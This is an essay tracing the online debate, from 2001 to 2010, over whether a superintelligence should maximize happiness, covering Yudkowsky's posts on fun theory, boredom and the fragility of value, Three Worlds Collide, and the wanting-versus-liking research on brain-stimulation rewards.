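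By 2012 Hibbard agreed with the second objection outright. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he said that hedonistic utilitarianism "is not an accurate summary of human values", and that reasonable people would not want a universe of tiny minds enjoying constant maximum pleasure. He still thought that any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn human values, but replied that it would not necessarily be motivated to act on them. Later that year Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged a mistake in his original proposal.

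### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky made his main case against happiness as a goal in posts on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2007. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* begins with his conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock said they would be so much better that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other.

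The example is useful because Yudkowsky accepts the feeling as described. He doesn't claim that the pill would wear off or that scientific work is more fun. One reader doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would look for its accomplishment and find nothing. Another replied in effect that similar experiences already happen. Some drugs give people a sense of having made a major discovery, which vanishes when the drug wears off, and people wake at night with an idea that seems brilliant, write it down, and find in the morning that it is worthless.

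Yudkowsky required both the discovery and someone's joy in it, because everything he valued involved people and their experiences somewhere. He asked himself whether he would value beautiful pictures on a screensaver in a closed room that nobody ever saw, and decided that he would not.

Hedonists often ask whether we would still want some good thing if it brought no happiness at all, and expect us to say no. Yudkowsky also says no, so that answer doesn't favor either view. He and the hedonists disagree only about cases like the pill, which gives the joy of discovery without the discovery.

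He extended the point to love. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with "mindless wallpaper" in a holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that simulates any place or company, even if they never knew where they were. This mattered to him because a powerful agent might be able to move people into such a place and replace everyone they loved with mindless copies without their noticing. An AI built to maximize happiness would have no reason to refrain if the copies made people happier.

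One of his supporting arguments was that if we do everything for our own happiness, it is hard to explain how we could care about anyone else's. This counts against the view that people pursue only their own pleasure, but not against hedonistic utilitarianism, which values everyone's happiness.

### The mother and the truck

A week earlier, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky had answered the claim that people pursue only their own states of mind. In his example, a philosopher says that a mother who seems to care about her son really wants to believe that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. But if she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, she won't be alive to feel happy. The philosopher falters and says that she did it because the decision felt important to her.

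Yudkowsky thought this answer should make us "leap out of our chairs in indignation", because the philosopher has changed the subject. A person who plans attaches value to outcomes, and works out the value of each action from the outcomes it may lead to. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

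Suppose the mother assigns a value of 100 to both of them surviving, 60 to only her son surviving, and 10 to only herself surviving. If she pushes him, he lives and she dies for certain. If she stands still, the truck has a 10% chance of stopping in time. Pushing is worth 60 and standing still is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so she pushes. The "importance" of the decision is the 60. Every action a planner chooses has such a number, even when the planner is a machine that wants paperclips, so the number can't show that the mother cares about her own feelings.

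The philosopher's original claim is true only if the numbers measure nothing but how the mother feels. Being dead then scores 0, so pushing is worth 0. She will push only if standing still is worth less than 0, which requires her life as a bereaved mother to score below about −11. Some parents might well say that such a life would be worse than death, so the claim is a serious one. But suppose she could also take the happy-belief drug from the case of the daughter abroad. If she cares only about her feelings, she should stand still and take the drug. If she pushes her son anyway, she also cares whether he lives.

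### Why evolution left people with many drives

Yudkowsky explained this variety of aims in *Thou Art Godshatter*, posted in November 2007. Natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, including the copies carried by relatives. Yet nobody had the concept before the twentieth century, and people today happily use contraception.

Actions affect fitness through long chains of events. An animal that eats fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No early brain could have reasoned that far ahead, but selection could favour brains that found fruit rewarding. It likewise produced separate rewards for sex, status, helping relatives, making allies and finding things out. When some brains later became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. Selection doesn't redesign, so it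 did not replace them with the single goal of fitness, as a sensible engineer might have. Selection for fitness alone therefore left people with many separate desires, which they pursue whether or not they lead to children.

The evolutionary account explains well why human desires are so varied and why they needn't serve the genes, but it is a weaker argument against hedonism. It doesn't rule out that selection attached one reward, pleasure, to many different things, so that fruit, friendship and discovery are all causes of a single good. The pill and truck examples suggest that people want some of these things for themselves. The neuroscience that Muehlhauser used in 2011 is also relevant to whether they do.

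In the comments on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a reader named Tim drew a different lesson from evolution. He argued that we should expect organisms to have approximately one terminal value, making copies of their genomes, and that those that deviate very much tend to be irrational or broken. Another commenter replied, seemingly correctly, that people do not consciously try to maximize their fitness and are broken only by the standards of a metaphor.

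### One principle to justify everything

In *Fake Utility Functions*, posted in December 2007, Yudkowsky discussed people who believe they have found the one moral principle from which all others follow. Many of them had written to him suggesting simple goals, such as happiness, to program into a superintelligence.

He thought they were mistaken in believing that they reasoned from the principle, when they already held many values and used the principle to justify them. Such a person would say that the AI would leave us our friends and art, because both make people happy, but that it wouldn't use electrodes, because that isn't *real* happiness. A machine given the same principle would not have those existing values to guide its conclusions.

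*Fake Fake Utility Functions*, a companion post, explains why he needed more than a month of other posts to reach this point. He wanted a real case of people misjudging what a simple criterion implies, and chose a mistake in biology. Some biologists had expected selection between groups to produce animals that bred less for the good of the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested this kind of selection on flour beetles by repeatedly founding new colonies from the groups with the fewest adults. Instead of evolving restraint, the beetles ate more of one another's eggs and larvae. The biologists had imagined the solution a considerate human would choose, but selection favored whatever kept the number of adults low.

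Hibbard's exchange with Powell fits Yudkowsky's description quite well, because Hibbard brought up love and meaningful work only when Powell mentioned pleasure centres. But a hedonist who accepts the consequences of his view isn't justifying anything after the fact. One commenter on the discovery-pill post, for example, said he would gladly have an AI keep all of humanity in a simulation of maximum happiness and saw no reason not to. Anyone who objects to his view has to say what is wrong with the simulation.

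People who accept many terminal values can also justify any verdict if they may add a new value whenever an example feels wrong. Yudkowsky's plan, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, was to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, rather than to give it a list of values.

### Does wanting something make it good?

The 2007 posts establish fairly well that people want things besides happiness. A commenter called Toby pointed out that this doesn't settle whether those things are good for them. He separated psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately aim only at their own happiness, from hedonism proper, the theory that only happiness makes a person's life go better. He rejected the first theory and accepted the second. He wrote that you could fight to avoid Stock's pill and your life might still go better if somebody slipped it into your drink.

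People often want what is bad for them, so Toby's position is coherent, and Yudkowsky can't disprove it by citing what he himself would refuse. Toby gave three reasons for his position when another commenter asked.

- Almost everything we want makes us happy, and when we really ask whether we would want it without the happiness, we find that we wouldn't. He suspected that people who disagree are failing to imagine the happiness gone. This is the test that Yudkowsky also passes, so at most it shows that a good life needs happiness.
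- Our lives can't go better because of something that never affects our minds, such as what somebody does behind closed doors. Many people will find this plausible, but anyone who agrees with Nozick about the secretly unfaithful mate already denies it, so it can't be used to persuade them.
- The rival view, on which a good life is one that satisfies a person's preferences, counts too much. If a husband and wife each want the other's life to go well, they seem to count twice, and a man may want a Ferrari only because he wrongly thinks it safe. Once we discard all such preferences, Toby thought, we are back at hedonism. But Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill rests on no false belief, and his wish to make a real discovery is a wish about his own life, so it survives both exclusions.

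Toby's distinction also shows that the two men were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was asking where he wanted to steer the future, so he could grant that the pill would make his own life go better and still not want a future full of people taking it. They still disagreed because Toby also believed that the most ethical life is the one that leads to the greatest total happiness. A reader addressed as Wei asked him whether that total wouldn't be highest with everyone wired up in vats, or with computers endlessly simulating one ultimately happy person, and if so, whether he thought we *should* want it. LessWrong users debated that question at length in 2010.

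Tim Cooijmans (2014) went further than Toby in *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a blog post replying to Yudkowsky. He denied that a theory of value has to explain behaviour at all. He could spend hours clicking around on Facebook, which brought him more misery than pleasure, but he felt no need to call whatever caused this a terminal value. He treated the mother in the same way. He argued that she carries out adaptations her genes built into her, so her jump is not evidence of what is valuable. If what we value had to explain our behaviour, he added, that value would have to be inclusive genetic fitness.

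The Facebook example shows that behaviour alone doesn't establish what someone values. But Cooijmans disowns the clicking when he thinks about it, while Yudkowsky stands by his refusal of the pill even after granting Stock every point about how it would feel. Yudkowsky's case rests on what people endorse on reflection, and Cooijmans reaches a different conclusion when he reflects. He says he can't conceive of anything being terminally valuable if it is neither pleasurable nor painful, just as he can't conceive of two and two making three. He would recognize a counterexample if he met one, but he can't describe what it would be like, and Yudkowsky's examples plainly don't strike him as candidates. Neither man has an argument here that should persuade the other.

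Cooijmans proposes that everyone should ideally get what they want, and failing that, "we can make them want what they get." If vanilla ice cream is plentiful and chocolate is scarce, a person who insists on chocolate imposes a burden that a change of taste would remove. Cooijmans calls this burden a "preferential footprint" and thinks we should make it as small as possible, which would leave us valuing only pleasure and pain, the things we can't help valuing. He notes that Yudkowsky wants chocolate and does not want to want vanilla.

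The proposal looks harmless in the case of ice cream because both men agree that the value of ice cream lies in eating and enjoying it. The mother's wish for her son to live is different. An AI that followed Cooijmans's advice could either save the son or change the mother so that she no longer minded losing him, and it would have a reason to prefer changing her whenever that took less effort.

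## December 2008 to February 2009: Fun theory and the case for complex values

Yudkowsky had refused the discovery pill, but anyone who saw nothing wrong with endless simple pleasure could still ask what he wanted instead. The question was harder for him than for most people because he hoped technology would let humans live for thousands or millions of years, and critics of life extension already wanted to know what people would do with all that time. He answered both questions in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias from December 2008 to January 2009, calling the subject Fun Theory. *Original Sequences*, an index of his early writing on the Alignment Forum, lists 26 posts under that name.

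"Fun" here covers whatever makes a life worth continuing, including hard work and friendship. A description of a good future can't refute hedonism, since a hedonist can always reply that more pleasure would improve it, but it does allow a fairer comparison with wireheading. An electrode looks attractive beside present life, with its illnesses and tedious jobs, yet a friendly superintelligence could remove the illnesses and the tedium. Wireheading therefore has to be better than the best life a superintelligence could make possible, which is the standard Nozick had set for his experience machine in 1989.

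### Challenge, novelty and company

In *High Challenge*, posted in December 2008, Yudkowsky starts from a familiar forecast in which machines do all the work and people fill their time with computer games. Games take effort too, so the makers could add a program that plays the difficult parts, or more simply make the game easy so that players collect gold and points faster. Continuing to remove effort in this way leads to a screen that reads "YOU WIN", which the player looks at forever. Nobody would want that game, so Yudkowsky concludes that players want to play as well as win, and that a good future would replace drudgery with better challenges rather than eliminate effort.

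One reader of the post described a game he enjoyed, which gave out points, gold and new items so steadily that playing it seemed "akin to wireheading". He added that good and poor players liked it equally. Games are therefore mixed evidence, since some keep people playing through challenge and others largely through steady rewards. A hedonist can also accept everything Yudkowsky observed. Present brains produce certain pleasures only in response to effort, so a game without effort is dull. An electrode that produced the same pleasures directly would make the effort unnecessary.

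A puzzle that takes a child an afternoon may take an adult a minute, so anyone who keeps improving needs new and harder puzzles. Yudkowsky took this up the next day in *Complex Novelty*, using a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, who lives as software, has set up a program that changes his enthusiasms from time to time. When the reader meets him, he loves carving table legs and has made more than 160,000. He isn't bored, because his mind no longer contains whatever would make him bored with them.

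Yudkowsky found this future disturbing and tried to explain what it lacked. He argued that an activity is new only if it teaches the person an insight they didn't already have. Tic-tac-toe is interesting until you see that careful play always ends in a draw. After that, another game teaches you nothing, even on a board of a different color. Chess can teach you for much longer, but a mind that keeps learning would eventually exhaust it too. A mind whose memory is fixed at N bits has only 2^N possible states, so given enough time it must return to one it has been in before. Each extra bit doubles the number of states. Yudkowsky therefore expected people to become more intelligent as they aged. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, he advised that they do so fast enough to make sense of their old experiences but slowly enough to get used to their new minds.

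Yudkowsky also wanted people to live by their own efforts. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, whereas writers of utopias usually imagine people relying on increasingly powerful buttons that they understand less and less. He suggested asking what a utopia's inhabitants could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies or with tools they know how to make. This demands more than contact with reality, because an AI that cured every disease and proved every theorem on request would produce real results that no person had achieved. Nozick's "result machine" had the same fault, and a superintelligence that wanted only to help could easily become one.

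Other people matter in this account partly because they are the most complicated things anyone deals with, and partly because we care what happens to them. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky considered artificial lovers that were not conscious and were built to suit their owners perfectly. Such a lover would spare its owner much frustration, but the owner would have no one to please and would lose the relationship that probably makes the greatest demands on most people's understanding. He preferred to alter men and women slightly so that they suited each other better.

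Yudkowsky's last main proposal, in *Continuous Improvement*, was that each person's life should keep getting better. Like Pearce's case, it starts from the fact that people get used to good fortune. Suppose a society can improve someone's life by 1,000 steps, and each step pleases them for a year before they get used to it. If all the steps come in the first year, they have one wonderful year and then nothing to look forward to. If one step comes each year, their life keeps improving for a thousand years. Improvement is much harder to sustain if each step has to be a fixed percentage of what people already have. Growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies a person's resources by about 10^86 in 20,000 years, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. So a very long life that keeps improving needs steps that people can enjoy without each being larger than the last.

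Pearce would change the brain so that people no longer needed steady improvement to feel good. Yudkowsky can't object that this is impossible, because in January he guessed that one could delete the habit of getting used to pleasures. Since adaptation could then be removed, his case for steady improvement has to rest on people wanting their lives to improve even if they would feel equally good without it. His case for challenge, novelty and company likewise has to rest on people wanting them for more than the feeling, because engineers could supply the feeling more easily.

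### Why a perfect searcher would never get bored

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) contains his most careful argument that one of these wants is a value in its own right. He names boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as one of three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. By boredom he means the desire not to do "the same thing" again and again, and the main difficulty is defining what counts as the same. Nobody minds that the laws of physics repeat every day, and few people are bored with breathing, but playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be boring, even if the pixels changed color.

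His solution, which he offers as a first approximation, sorts activities by level. Low-level activities such as breathing and cell division support everything else, and we can't avoid repeating them. High-level ones such as thinking, or caring about other minds, are part of who we are and general enough to leave room for endless variety. He thinks we should seek novelty in between. He illustrates the danger of getting this wrong with a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because every game is different. Once it can watch its own code run, it sees itself sort the possible moves and extend the best one over and over, and it might then find all chess the same. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence would do this to him, though he doesn't expect it. Several readers suggested a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with something they are doing only as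 a means to something else.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored. Any agent that learns has to choose between *exploiting* the best option it knows and *exploring* others that might be better. A sensible agent will sometimes try something new, since it would otherwise miss improvements, but in his view it will do so only while exploring is useful.

Suppose an agent plays one computer game a day and wants the greatest total enjoyment. It has an unlimited supply of untried games, each with a fixed score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and one day's play reveals a game's score exactly. An untried game scores 5.5 on average, so if the best game found so far scores 8, trying a new one lowers that day's enjoyment by an average of 2.5 points. But the new game has a one in ten chance of scoring 9 and a one in ten chance of scoring 10, so trying it adds an average of 0.1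 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 points to every later day. Trying it therefore raises expected total enjoyment if more than 2.5/0.3, or about 8.3, days remain afterwards.

| Best score so far | Average cost on the day of a trial | Average gain on each later day | Later days needed for a trial to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0 | a trial never pays |

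An agent with 1,000 days ahead of it will almost certainly keep trying new games until it finds one that scores 10. That takes ten trials on average, and the chance of needing more than 50 is about 0.5%. It then plays that game every day for the remaining 990 days or so. With a million days, it still needs only about ten trials, and then plays the same game about 999,990 times. The longer it lives, the smaller the share of its life spent on anything new, which is the opposite of what most people would want from a long life.

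If the agent and a human player had the full list of scores at the start, the agent would go straight to a game that scores 10 and never play another. The human would play it for a week and then want a change, despite having nothing left to learn about which game is best. If boredom were only a by-product of efficient search, it would disappear once there was nothing left to search for.

Yudkowsky's own example is a paperclip machine that would at first invest heavily in research on better ways to make paperclips. As the research yielded less, the machine would spend more of its resources on repeating the best method it had found. He also imagined aliens who lacked our kind of boredom. All of them might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, while machines without consciousness looked for a better one. The search can thus be completely separate from the enjoyment,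 whereas human boredom makes people want to do some of the searching.

A commenter objected that this result describes an agent that has finished searching, and that an efficient agent does behave as if bored while most of its options are unexplored. He is right about that early stage. If the games' scores also changed over time, the agent would have to keep checking them for as long as it lived. A society of such agents with a universe to settle might do new things for a very long time. But how much they explored would still depend on the rewards of exploring, and that amount might not suit us.

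The psychology paper *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps an organism decide when to stop exploiting and start exploring. In its experiments, people found tasks more boring when there was less to learn from them, and explored more when they were bored. The paper also suggests that seeking information is so important to learning that it may have acquired "its own value, independent of immediate reward". This fits Yudkowsky's claim that evolution gave people boredom for the sake of exploration, and that they now explore for its own sake.

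Robin Hanson, whose blog it was, asked whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they want a new car or a promotion for status, without expecting to learn anything from it. Another reader contrasted people who play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need the newest *Final Fantasy*, and thought a friendly AI would waste energy by forcing ever more complex games on the first group. Defenders answered that the *Mario Kart* players notice finer details, or play against friends, who never play quite the same way twice. Someone else complained that if rewatching a film counts as novelty, the word has lost its ordinary meaning. This is a real risk for the theory, because defenders who can find something new in any repetition are no longer making a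 claim about what people want.

A hedonist could also reply to the example of the full list that the human player may have switched games only because the old one had stopped being fun, in which case the aim was pleasure all along. One test is to offer the player a treatment that makes the ten-thousandth game as delightful as the first. Someone who only wanted the delight should accept, and would then live much as Peer does. Someone who values novelty for itself would refuse, or at least see a loss. Yudkowsky would refuse, but one commenter saw no reason "not to 'collapse … into orgasmium'" once people had met their other utilitarian obligations. The argument therefore succeeds against the view that any clever machine will share our boredom, which is what a designer of a friendly AI most needs to know, but it doesn't show that anyone who accepts the treatment has made a mistake.

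### If one value is missing

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Complexity of Value* defines the term as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even their shortest complete description would be long. If only happiness mattered, the description could be short, provided "happiness" can itself be defined briefly. To suggest how long the description might be, the version of the entry on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror site, reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. A hedonist can accept that people value all of these and say that pleasure makes them worth valuing.

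In *Value is Fragile*, posted at the end of January 2009, Yudkowsky also argued that a future that doesn't reliably inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, a mind with nearly all of human value except boredom would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. His other two examples were the mind that only feels it has helped a friend and the unconscious discoverer. He thought that losing any one of the three values these minds lack would ruin everything, but said that this isn't true of every value.

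The wiki entry compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. The comparison makes the thesis clear but gives no reason to believe it. Telephone numbers are designed to work only when every digit is right, whereas a holiday with nine of the ten things you hoped for is usually still good.

Whether values are more like telephone numbers or more like holidays depends on how they combine. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to spend on ten goods, and each good is worth the square root of what it receives, so that extra spending brings less and less. If the total value is the *sum* of the ten, the best plan spends 10 units on each, for a total of 10 × √10, or about 31.6. An AI whose goal omits one good will spend nothing on it and about 11.1 units on each of the others, for a total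 of 30, which is about 5 per cent lower. If the total is instead the *product* of the ten, the same omission makes it zero, because one factor is zero.

Consciousness does seem to work like a factor in a product, since it is hard to see what good the remaining things would do anyone without it. Jazz seems to work like a term in a sum, because a civilization without it would have lost something but might still be magnificent. The reply that losing a few values does little harm is therefore true of many values, but Yudkowsky's thesis requires only a few that work like consciousness. An AI's designers would still have to know which values are of which kind.

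Boredom is a less certain case than consciousness, but leaving it out also does unusual damage, for a different reason. In the sum, spreading resources over ten goods was best only because each extra unit of the same good was worth less. Otherwise, the AI would put everything into whichever good gave most. The desire for variety similarly makes repeated experiences worth less. If a repeat is worth as much as the original, the best plan is to find the best experience and make as many copies as possible, which would lose every value that experience lacks. How bad this would be depends on what a repeat is worth, and someone who thinks a billion identical wonderful days are worth a billion times as much as one would not consider it a disaster.

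Yudkowsky expected two other objections. The first was that a superintelligence would notice that its goal was stupid and change it. But it could judge the goal only by the goal itself, so a paperclip maximizer that asked whether to keep making paperclips would find that doing so leads to the most paperclips. The second, which he called cosmopolitan, was that it is narrow-minded to insist on human values when alien ones might be just as good. He had held a similar view himself, and still welcomed a future of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand. But he pointed out that most people who want such a future imagine minds that are conscious, curious and different from one another, and so rely on human values without noticing. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't create a wonderful and mysterious universe, either on purpose or by accident.

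This second reply works well against someone who would be dismayed by the paperclips. It has less force against a hedonist, who knows exactly which outcome to prefer. By the hedonist's standard, a galaxy that replays one ecstatic moment is the best possible result, and calling it worthless assumes that something besides pleasure matters. *Value is Fragile* explains what a person with many values stands to lose if an AI lacks some of them, but it can't show that anyone ought to have many values. A year later, Wei Dai argued that even a person with complex values might end up favouring a simple outcome.

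### Would a world without pain be better?

Most of the Fun Theory posts are about things to keep or add. Yudkowsky's *Serious Stories* (2009), from early January, is about whether to remove pain, and in it he answers Pearce by name. He starts by observing that no one has written a utopia where readers would want to live. Writers learn that stories need conflict, and nearly all the greatest stories are tragedies. This suggests an argument that people need some pain, because a world without it would contain no stories worth reading, and you wouldn't want to live in a world you wouldn't want to read about.

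Yudkowsky didn't accept the argument as it stood. He said a good story and a good life have different requirements, since most people go for years without meeting an assassin and don't miss it. One reader said he loved visiting fictional worlds where people faced terrible obstacles, but in his own life he wanted to sit at his computer doing accounting. Yudkowsky also wondered whether stories might need only striving and not suffering, or whether great stories are tragic because happiness isn't intense enough to move a reader. As people are now made, a torturer can hurt someone far more than the most skilful lover can please them, and that imbalance might be something to fix.

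Yudkowsky thought Pearce was "very probably right about the feasibility part" of eliminating pain. He considered whether removing the worst pains would just make the next worst unbearable, so that a speck of dust in the eye became the new torture. Human brains have separate circuits for reward and punishment, so they may not respond like a perfectly rational planner, who would make the same choices if every outcome, death included, improved by the same amount. As evidence, Yudkowsky cited people born unable to feel pain, who have to check themselves for cuts and burns but who, as far as he had heard, don't find a shortage of pleasure intolerable. He guessed that an urge to avoid harm could replace pain without hurting.

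The remaining question was whether he wanted it. He thought keeping the world's present amount of pain would be absurd, because nobody had chosen that amount with care. But instead of Pearce's plan, he proposed what he called "the path of courage". It would remove the pain that grinds people down, such as starvation and years of abuse, and make minds harder to damage, so that nobody would be broken. It would keep the pain of a burnt finger, of having hurt a friend, and of the end of a love affair.

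His only positive reason for preferring this was caution. He wasn't sure how many large pieces of human nature one could delete before the rest collapsed into something simpler, such as a machine for maximizing pleasure. This is a fair worry about any hurried redesign of the brain, though a weaker one if the change is gradual and reversible. It is not an objection to Pearce's goal. Yudkowsky seems to have known this, because he went on to undermine his own preference. He suggested that he might merely be afraid of a very different world, and that children who had grown up without cancer or slavery might see heartbreak as the obvious next thing to abolish. He asked whether there was then any point in delaying the last step, and ended the post with "I don't know."

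He didn't directly answer the two parts of Pearce's case that bear most on value: that nobody has the right to impose suffering on someone who doesn't want it, and that happiness needs no justification. Their disagreement here is narrower than the one over wireheading. Both want to abolish most suffering and want people to keep responding to events, but they disagree about whether the worst events should still hurt.

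### The Superhappies' offer

Three weeks later, Yudkowsky (2009) explored the same question in a science fiction story, *Three Worlds Collide*, published in eight parts from 30 January. In his introduction to the collected version, he says he wrote it to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics" and other matters, and that it was both widely popular and widely criticized.

A human starship sent to investigate an exploding star meets two alien species. The Babyeaters, who are less advanced than humans, eat most of their own children while the children are conscious and terrified, and they regard this as the foundation of morality. The humans are appalled and consider stopping them by force. The Superhappies are far more advanced and better armed than humans. They have eliminated their own pain, and they see humans roughly as the humans see the Babyeaters, because human parents let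 their children suffer unnecessarily.

The Superhappies propose a compromise in which all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before they become conscious, and the Superhappies are even willing to have these unconscious infants scream and plead. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment, and the Superhappies would take on some human values, such as a taste for art and jokes. Humans and Superhappies would also start wanting to eat unconscious babies, so that each side gave up something. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies intend to change them anyway. The captain, Akon, thinks humanity has no choice but to accept.

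Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", subtitled *Last Tears*, humanity accepts, and people on Earth wait for the aliens to come and take their sorrows away. In the "True Ending", *Sacrificial Fire*, the Ship's Confessor stuns Akon because Akon would keep his word. The Confessor's job is to intervene if a commander goes mad, but Akon is sane. The crew then fly to the human colony of Huygens and make its star explode, which cuts the only route from the aliens to Earth. The colony has fifteen billion people and less than four hours to evacuate, so most of them die. In the last seconds the ship's pilot sends a message to the rest of the species: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

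Readers helped decide which ending was canonical. When Yudkowsky posted *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part, he said that the second ending would become the true one only if somebody suggested its solution in the comments before he published the first. The idea of a true ending comes from Japanese visual novels, which often have both a normal and a true ending. Several readers soon proposed blowing up Huygens. Others thought the bargain absurdly one-sided, because humans would give up their identity in return for alien jokes. One suspected that both alien species were puppets of a godlike being toying with the humans. Another agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading the story and took this as a sign of manipulation, since fiction had persuaded him without giving him a reason.

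Many readers preferred the ending that Yudkowsky presented as a defeat. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an unsigned page on a storytelling wiki, calls this one of the most common reactions, though that is an impression rather than a count. According to the page, this is because the usual reasons for rejecting wireheading don't apply to the Superhappies. Wireheads have no friends and neither make nor discover anything, whereas the Superhappies have friends, make things and travel to an exploding star out of curiosity. John Stuart Mill said that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, but the page describes the story's choice as one between Socrates dissatisfied and "Archimedes satisfied", and calls choosing Socrates hard to defend.

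This is a good criticism. The Superhappies seem to have nearly everything Yudkowsky had spent two months saying a good future needs, including novelty, company and real events to be happy about. They are much more like Pearce's descendants than like the rat with its lever. So the pilot's last words defend unhappiness itself, rather than a complex human life against a simple one. Unhappiness was the one thing Yudkowsky had been unable to decide about three weeks before. In the comments he acknowledged that the aliens were appealing, since he had made them as nice as a species could be while remaining opposed to human values, and he noted that some readers had come to agree with them.

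The readers' preferences are still weak evidence of whether they would choose a life without pain, because the endings differ in too many other ways. Someone may prefer the Normal Ending only because it doesn't kill billions of people, or because they expect the Superhappies to find another route to Earth eventually. A reader who would happily give up pain might choose the True Ending because nobody asked for humanity's consent, or because of the babies. One commenter came closer to isolating the question by suggesting that the Superhappies switch pain off in everyone at birth and let people switch it back on. This would address the aliens' main complaint, that children suffer before they are old enough to have an opinion, and adults who agreed with the pilot could still choose to be unhappy sometimes.

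## January 2010: Are wireheads happy? The experiments on wanting and liking

Nearly everyone in the debate so far had assumed that wireheading would feel good. Yudkowsky refused the discovery pill while granting that it would be delightful, and the readers who disagreed with him wanted the pleasure. In January 2010 Scott Alexander, who posted on LessWrong as Yvain, questioned this assumption. He set aside the philosophical question of what happiness is and asked whether wireheads are having fun "in the totally literal sense".

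In *Are wireheads happy?*, Alexander argued that wireheads may want the current without enjoying it. People and animals who lose it get upset and will do anything to get it back, which suggests that it makes them happy but may show only how much they want it. Neuroscientists had begun to distinguish wanting, the motivational pull of a reward, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. The two usually go together, but if different brain processes produce them, an electrode could switch on wanting without liking. Someone who had a black-market surgeon put in the wire might then feel no happiness, only a fierce desire to keep the current running.

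He had noticed the same split in himself. Most of the time he felt no desire for Pringles, and he could name dozens of foods he preferred. But after the first chip, his motivation to eat a second "goes through the roof", although the chips tasted no better. He had also tried to write a novel, and he enjoyed every second of the writing but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down to it.

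Alexander thought this undermined economists' habit of inferring people's values from their choices. On that view, if a man neglects his family to work overtime for an iPhone, he values the iPhone more, whatever he says. Alexander suggested that the man may enjoy his family more but be more motivated to work. A reader using the name Benthamite pointed out that the argument confused two meanings of "utility". Alexander had written that whatever a person chooses has the higher utility by definition, then treated this as the utility that utilitarians try to maximize, which is pleasure or good. He accepted the criticism.

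The distinction between wanting and liking is only a small problem for hedonists, who can say that an electrode that produces wanting without liking is the wrong electrode. It is more awkward for anyone who judges what is good for a creature by its behaviour, because by that standard almost nothing is better for a rat than pressing the lever that stimulates its brain.

Alexander listed two sources, David Pearce's site wireheading.com and a New York Times article on dopamine. Pearce, the best-known advocate of engineered happiness, had always considered electrodes a poor way to produce it, and the main scientific argument against wireheading reached LessWrong through him. Alexander was summarizing the research at second hand, and parts of his summary don't match the experiments.

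### Rats that worked for a current

James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, discovered the effect by accident. They had meant to stimulate a region of the rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but in one animal the electrode missed and landed in another nerve pathway. In a 1956 article quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that this rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock to the brain. Later the experimenters withheld food from an animal for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. They gave it the brain shock halfway along one arm. It went to that spot, stopped, and never reached the food.

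Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. The figures here come from SimpleStudy's revision notes for students, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The experiment used 15 rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour, and the experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat responded at least once. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals while the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent when it didn't. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never pressed while the current was available but pressed in 21 to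 31 per cent of intervals once it was gone, so they were probably avoiding the current.

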